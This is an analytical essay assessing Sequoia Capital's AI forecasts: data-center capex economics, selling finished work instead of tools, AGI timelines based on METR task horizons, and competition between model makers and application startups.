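The owner of the railroad tracks between San Francisco and Los Angeles can charge a good price because there is room for only so many lines. But a GPU owner rents out computing by the hour against many competitors. Cahn argued that when a business is expensive to build and cheap to operate, competition pushes prices down to little more than operating costs, as with airlines.

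He also pointed out that the railroads lost a great deal of investors' money, so a technology can be as useful as its promoters hoped and still be a bad investment.

His last reason was that chips, unlike railroad tracks, lose value quickly as better ones come out. Nvidia had announced a chip, the B100, with 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor for 25% more money. That halves the price of a given amount of computing. Once the new chip was easy to get, anyone who had just bought the older one would have to rent it out at about half the price they had expected.

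Goldman Sachs published a similar warning the same month, titled *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* Jim Covello, the bank's head of equity research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve to justify roughly a trillion dollars of spending. Covello doubted that the technology was useful enough, whereas Cahn expected it to create enormous value but doubted that the owners of data centers would collect it.

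The investor Gavin Baker later disputed the skeptics' view, citing the financial accounts of the companies buying the most GPUs. He argued that these companies were earning higher returns on their capital than before, and that no GPUs were sitting unused, or "dark", as fiber-optic cable had after the telecom bubble of 2000.

The argument about idle chips has held up well. In October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost as soon as it was ready, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻.

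Returns on capital are weaker evidence because accounting spreads the cost of a server over its expected life. Google spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, about 65% of it (roughly $33 billion) on servers and networking equipment that it expects to last six years. It will therefore charge only about $5.6 billion a year against its profits for this equipment. If the equipment is worth replacing after three years, the true annual cost is twice as high, and Google is overstating its current profits.

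The spending reduces cash flow immediately. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four companies had $62 billion in cash flow left after capex, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and Amazon, Google and Meta were negative in the last quarter. Some of the profit is also circular. Amazon's second-quarter results included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic, one of its large customers.

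### Why companies keep spending

Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* starts with a thought experiment. Suppose you knew that AI would matter as much as the internet, and you owned the only AI company. Cahn thinks you would build slowly, wait for some revenue, and change your data center designs as you learned. Real companies rush because they have rivals. Whenever Microsoft spends more, Amazon has a reason to match it, and a company that waits may find the land and power already taken. Overbuilding can even be rational if it keeps out competitors that couldn't survive a large write-off. So a company's capex is a less reliable sign of how much demand it expects than it seems.

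The big technology companies (the hyperscalers) also carry most of the risk if demand disappoints. Cahn's *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* describes developers who won't start construction until a hyperscaler has signed a 15- or 20-year lease, and lenders who finance GPUs because a hyperscaler guarantees the rent. Cahn called this arrangement fragile because orders would collapse all along the chain if the hyperscalers lost confidence. They have since made further commitments. At the end of September 2026, Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

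### Cahn's forecasts

Cahn's formula has held up better than his predictions about timing. In 2023, he expected the GPU shortage to turn into a glut, which hasn't happened yet, though it still may. The shortage did ease, and at the end of 2024 he wrote in Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2025* of an "epic decline" in the price of computing, which he expected to continue. But by July 2026 computing was scarce again. In *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, Millward (2026) reports Jassy saying that Amazon couldn't meet demand that year and probably wouldn't in 2027 either. Microsoft's finance chief said much the same in October.

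The bubble has kept growing since June 2024, when Cahn wrote in an essay that it was "reaching a tipping point." Nvidia's data center sales are now almost three times the rate he used in that essay. An investor who sold Nvidia shares because of his warning would have missed most of this growth.

*AI in 2025* also predicted that capex would stabilize that year, because Microsoft's and Google's spending seemed to be leveling off. This was wrong. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. A few months before *AI in 2025*, Cahn had used game theory to explain why none of them could risk slowing down, and that argument predicted their spending better than the trend at Microsoft and Google did.

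Cahn's *AI in 2026* predicted a "Year of Delays" for data centers, which take about two years to build. This prediction was partly right. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion or more it had forecast, and that its finance chief blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. But total capex set a record. Cahn had also said that the telltale sign of delays would be hyperscalers storing new chips in warehouses, and Amazon, at least, was using its chips immediately.

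Investors lost some confidence in the fall of 2026. On October 22 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy stock index, had its steepest one-day fall since June, EconoTimes reported. Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% on October 29, its worst trading day ever, and lost $500 billion in market value. Amazon dropped about 7% after reporting its results that evening.

The sell-off supports Cahn's worry about who pays for the data centers more than his forecast of a glut. Alphabet's shares fell even though Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors were worried about slower growth in its search business, which helps pay for the data centers. Amazon's free cash flow had fallen from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

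## The claim that AI companies will sell finished work

Cahn's figures imply that customers may soon have to pay around $630 billion a year for AI. Huang and Grady put the whole opportunity in cloud software at $350 billion. If both numbers are roughly right, software budgets can't repay the cost of the data centers. In Sequoia's *Generative AI's Act o1*, published in October 2024, they proposed a larger source of money, the amount companies spend on people. They argued that AI companies would stop selling tools to workers and start selling the work itself.

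### From longer thinking to a market worth trillions

OpenAI had just released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. The computation it uses to do this is called inference-time compute, as opposed to the compute used in training. Huang and Grady explained the idea with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned to imitate experts from about 30 million moves, but imitation alone wasn't enough to beat the best players. During a game it also simulated many possible continuations, scored them, and chose the move with the best expected result. It played better the longer it searched. OpenAI reported that o1's answers similarly improved with more thinking time.

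Scoring is the hard part of the method. A program can score a game of Go by playing it to the end and a piece of code by running it, but there is no such test for the first draft of an essay or a travel itinerary. Huang and Grady therefore thought the method would be strongest in coding, math and science.

Sequoia was right about this. It asked whether a model that could think for days or decades would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. Work that is hard to check has lagged, as Sequoia expected. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI tests for its own research, and its staff found none of the tests good enough to use. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, at "borderline above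 the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

Huang and Grady argued that a general model lacks information about how a particular company does things, so somebody has to build software around it that splits a job into steps and checks the results. They called this a "cognitive architecture". Their example was Factory, whose coding agent identifies which parts of a program depend on each other, proposes changes, writes tests, and asks a person to review the result before merging it. They thought AI researchers had no wish to learn such details for every trade. It was "economically rational for them to stop at the API", meaning that model makers would sell access to their models and leave the products to others.

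Software companies usually charge for each employee who uses the product. Sierra, which makes AI customer service agents, charges for each case they resolve. Huang and Grady called this "service-as-a-software" and concluded that the market for AI is the services market, "measured in the trillions of dollars".

Charging by result moves the risk of failure from the customer to the seller. Sierra charges $5 for a resolved case that would cost about $20 with a human agent, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026). Suppose each attempt costs $1 in computing (an invented figure) and the agent tries 100 cases. Resolving 60 brings in $300, for a gross margin of 67%, while resolving 30 brings in $150, for a margin of 33%. A company that charges per employee would earn the same in both cases. The two sides also have to agree on what "resolved" means, since a customer who gives up and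 closes the chat can be hard to tell from a satisfied one.

Sierra can hand a difficult case to a person. Huang and Grady advised companies without that option to start with a "copilot", which helps a professional, and move to an "autopilot" once the copilot had proved itself.

### Where Sequoia advised investors to put their money

In the same essay, Huang and Grady ranked the layers of the industry for venture investors. They called infrastructure a "terrible place" to be because hyperscalers were spending for strategic reasons, with little regard for returns. They considered models hardly better. Hyperscalers could afford to invest in model makers because the money came back as payments for computing, and Huang and Grady thought financial investors were dazzled by the science. They found developer tools more promising and ranked applications best. About 20 application companies had reached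 $1 billion in revenue during the move to cloud computing, and another 20 or so during the move to smartphones.

Those counts are less helpful than they look because they leave out how many application companies failed. An investor in 2024 had to pick the next 20 from thousands. There were only a handful of leading model makers, so an investor who bought shares in all of them would have owned the winner.

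Sequoia didn't stick to the ranking. It later put about $3 billion into Anthropic, and Sonya Huang's profile on the firm's website lists Etched, a chip startup that builds infrastructure, as a 2026 investment.

### Why a wage bill is an upper bound

In May 2025, at Sequoia's yearly conference for founders, AI Ascent, the partners gave an even larger estimate of the market. They said the market open to AI was at least ten times the size of the software market when cloud computing began, according to ProductGeeks' *Nature doesn't like vacuum*. They also warned about "vibe revenue", which comes from customers who are curious about a product but haven't changed how they work. They advised founders to check usage and retention before trusting their own sales figures.

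Buhler put the services market at $10 trillion. Sequoia's *The $10 Trillion AI Revolution* supports this with a historical comparison. The first factory system came 67 years after the steam engine, and the modern assembly line came 144 years after that. For AI, Buhler treats the first GPU (1999) as the steam engine and the first "AI factory" (2016) as the factory, a gap of 17 years, and expects the "cognitive assembly line" in the 2020s. But if the second step shortens by the same factor as the first, it would take about 37 years, and the assembly line would arrive around 2053. Buhler could also have chosen many other events for the comparison.

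Julien Bek, another Sequoia partner, makes the most careful version of the argument in *Services*, from March 2026. He gives the example of a company that pays $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for an accountant. Across the economy, he says, companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software. He recommends starting with work that companies already outsource, such as drafting confidentiality agreements, because replacing a supplier is easier than reorganizing a department. He then counts all spending on labor in a field, in-house and outsourced, as the addressable market.

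The customer service example shows where the forecast goes wrong. Handling 100 cases used to cost $2,000 in human labor. The agent resolves 60 of them for $300, and people handle the other 40 for $800. The customer saves $900, and the AI company collects 15% of the old wage bill. The same share of $10 trillion would be $1.5 trillion a year. But that figure assumes that AI can do 60% of all services, and that competitors don't push the price per resolved case down from $5 toward the $1 it costs to provide.

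AI companies may earn much less than the spending they replace. Beliƫnas (2026), replying to Bek in a financial technology newsletter, estimated that companies spend three cents on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. At that rate, replacing the whole $10 trillion spent on people would bring AI companies $300 billion, less than Huang and Grady's figure for cloud software.

Spending could exceed the old wage bill only if customers bought much more of the work. Huang and Grady expected this in security testing, where most companies hire human testers only when they have to and might test constantly if it were cheap. In *The Cognitive Revolution*, a September 2026 Sequoia essay, Buhler makes the general case by citing the economist William Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. At a quarter of the old price, though, customers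 have to buy four times as much just to keep spending level. That seems plausible for security tests and medical second opinions but unlikely for tax returns.

### AGI as "the ability to figure things out"

Selling finished work requires an AI that can complete it. In January 2026, Grady and Huang announced in *2026: This is AGI* that such systems had arrived. They defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and admitted that, as investors, they had no authority to propose a technical definition. In their account, ChatGPT supplied knowledge in 2022, and o1 added reasoning in 2024. Long-horizon agents had now added the last part, the ability to work on a task for a long time and correct their own mistakes.

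They illustrated this with a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent finds that job titles don't show who is good at the job, so it looks through conference talks, checks which speakers have a real following, and narrows the list to one person. It drafts an email to her 31 minutes after starting. The story ends before anyone is hired, whereas a recruiter who charges by result earns a fee only when somebody takes the job.

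Grady and Huang thought that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes. They combined this with METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months to forecast when agents would manage a day's, a year's and a century's work. The table repeats the calculation from January 2026, with an eight-hour day and a 2,000-hour working year. The last column uses the shorter doubling time in METR's November 2026 update, which Faisal gives as 3.6 months.

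| Length of task | Doublings needed | Grady and Huang's date | At 7 months | At 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 4 | 2028 | May 2028 | March 2027 |
| A year | 12 | 2034 | January 2033 | August 2029 |
| A century | 18.6 | 2037 | November 2036 | August 2031 |

Their arithmetic is about right, but the seven-month doubling time was out of date when they published. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already estimated that year's doubling time at about 135 days, or four and a half months. By early 2026 the longest task on METR's measure was 12 hours, according to Foundation Capital's *Software, meet your new user*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week.

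On this measure, models reached the day-long task two years early, but Grady and Huang misread the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the headline figure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, which few customers would call reliable. That length is how long the task takes a human expert, whereas the 31 minutes in the recruiting story is how long the agent ran. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the two times can't be plotted on the same curve.

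The time-horizon trend also has a statistical problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Models could therefore extend their time horizon from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The old trend included that easy stretch, so progress should have slowed in the following years, but the measured pace increased.

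METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they come with full instructions and a computer can score the result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with what OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI. By Naam's figures, as Faisal reports them, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Some of the gap may come from employees giving AI tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam takes up. Still, both companies' figures are below the 30 minutes that Grady and Huang assumed ten months earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

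Cahn had taken a very different view a month before *This is AGI*. He wrote in Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* that the "new consensus" put AGI in the 2030s at the earliest, and he expected people outside Silicon Valley to accept this during the year. He used the term for a sudden event that transforms the economy, while Grady and Huang used it for an assistant that can be left alone with a problem. Grady and Huang were more accurate about the speed of progress, but Cahn's doubts about a sudden transformation look better founded, given how poorly the same models do on ordinary office work.

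### Competition from the model makers

The weakest part of *Act o1* is its prediction that model makers would only sell access to their models. Foundation Capital reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was writing 4% of all public code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, when the agent was little more than a year old. OpenAI sells a rival product called Codex. Both compete with Factory, which Huang and Grady had used as an example of a business that model makers would leave alone. Model makers were likely to enter coding first, because AI researchers write software all day and don't need anyone to explain the work to them.

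At AI Ascent 2025, Sequoia's partners said that model makers were increasingly competing in applications, and Huang said in the same session that coding had reached "screaming product-market fit" (*AI Ascent 2025*). Bek wrote in 2026 that founders were right to fear the next version of Claude would turn their product into a feature. He advised them to sell the work instead, because a better model then makes the service cheaper to provide.

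This only helps if customers can't get the same work from the model directly. A company that wants a confidentiality agreement can pay Crosby, one of Bek's examples, or ask Claude to draft one. If Claude's draft is good enough, Crosby can offer only a person who takes responsibility for the agreement. Some customers will pay for that, but probably much less than they used to pay a law firm.

At Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026*, Grady told founders who build on the big labs' models to "get MAD", short for moats, affordance and diffusion. He used "diffusion" to mean the gap between what models can do and what large companies have put to use. That gap is an opportunity, but it closes as those companies catch up.

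Model makers have earned more revenue than application startups so far. In December 2025 Cahn saw two killer apps, coding and ChatGPT, and expected each to approach or pass $10 billion in revenue that year. Nearly a dozen other startups were on their way to $100 million each, or a little over $1 billion in total. He predicted that 2026 would bring a group of startups that had grown quickly from no revenue to $1 billion. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had already announced $1 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025. Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have reached about $131 billion between them. Some of that comes from application companies paying for models, so not all of it is revenue that startups lost to the labs.

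A year earlier, in Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2025*, Cahn had named five "finalists" among the model makers, each with a distinct strength: Google owned everything from chips to models, OpenAI had its brand, Anthropic had its researchers, xAI built data centers quickly, and Meta gave its models away. Anthropic and OpenAI made the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities in late 2026, so those two picks were good. The list included no Chinese company, though within about three months METR was testing DeepSeek's R1.

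Cahn also expected AI search to spread, with a separate search engine for each profession, such as Harvey for lawyers and OpenEvidence for doctors. A year later search was no longer on his list of killer apps, unless it counts as part of ChatGPT. The essays also describe Harvey in different ways. Huang and Grady called it an "AI lawyer" in October 2024, Cahn treated it as a search engine two months later, and a January 2026 essay said it "functions as an Associate". In March 2026 Bek described it as a copilot that law firms buy, though one moving quickly toward autopilot. Only Bek specified who pays and for what, and by his description Harvey was still mostly selling a tool.

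### How far the change has gone

Sierra is still Sequoia's standard example of charging by result, and the evidence beyond individual companies is thin. Bek wrote that the fastest-growing AI companies of 2025 were copilots. Anthropic, which has grown faster than any of them, charges for usage and subscriptions. One obstacle is how companies buy things. Sequoia's *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models ft. Bret Taylor of Sierra* lists takeaways from an interview with Sierra's co-founder, including that a subscription sometimes suits a customer's purchasing department better, even where charging by use seems more logical. Bek points out that copilot companies also have a reason to hesitate, since Harvey, for example, would compete with the law firms that are its customers if it started selling legal work to companies.

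By Bek's account, software engineering makes up more than half of all AI tool use across professions, and every other field is below 10%. He takes this as a sign of what is coming in other fields, because he thinks most professions involve a lot of rule-following that AI can take over. But coding may be unusual, because tests quickly show whether the work is right. Huang and Grady's explanation of o1 supports this reading.

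*Act o1* does not settle what will happen to established software companies. Sequoia's clients had asked whether AI would destroy the firm's older cloud investments. The partners first answered no, because those companies could use the same models and already had the customers. By the end of the essay, the partners were "no longer so sure" because of Day.ai, a startup that builds a customer database from a user's email and calendar with almost no setup.

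Stock market investors had the same worry in early 2026, which the press called the "SaaS-pocalypse", after software as a service. In March, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Why Sequoia’s Alfred Lin isn’t worried about the SaaS-pocalypse* that Lin, who co-leads Sequoia, didn't share it. Sequoia owns both older software companies and the startups that might replace them, so he had reasons to sound calm. A fall in share prices also reflects investors' expectations, and customers may take years to leave a system that holds all their records.

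Huang and Grady also predicted that computing would move from "massive pre-training clusters toward inference clouds", data centers that give a model more computing power for harder questions. Demand for running models has grown, but pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, hasn't faded. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the prediction error of its models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Both better methods and bigger clusters can lower the error, so this doesn't show how OpenAI divides its chips between training and answering questions. It does mean that pretraining was far from exhausted as a way to improve models when Huang and Grady made their prediction.
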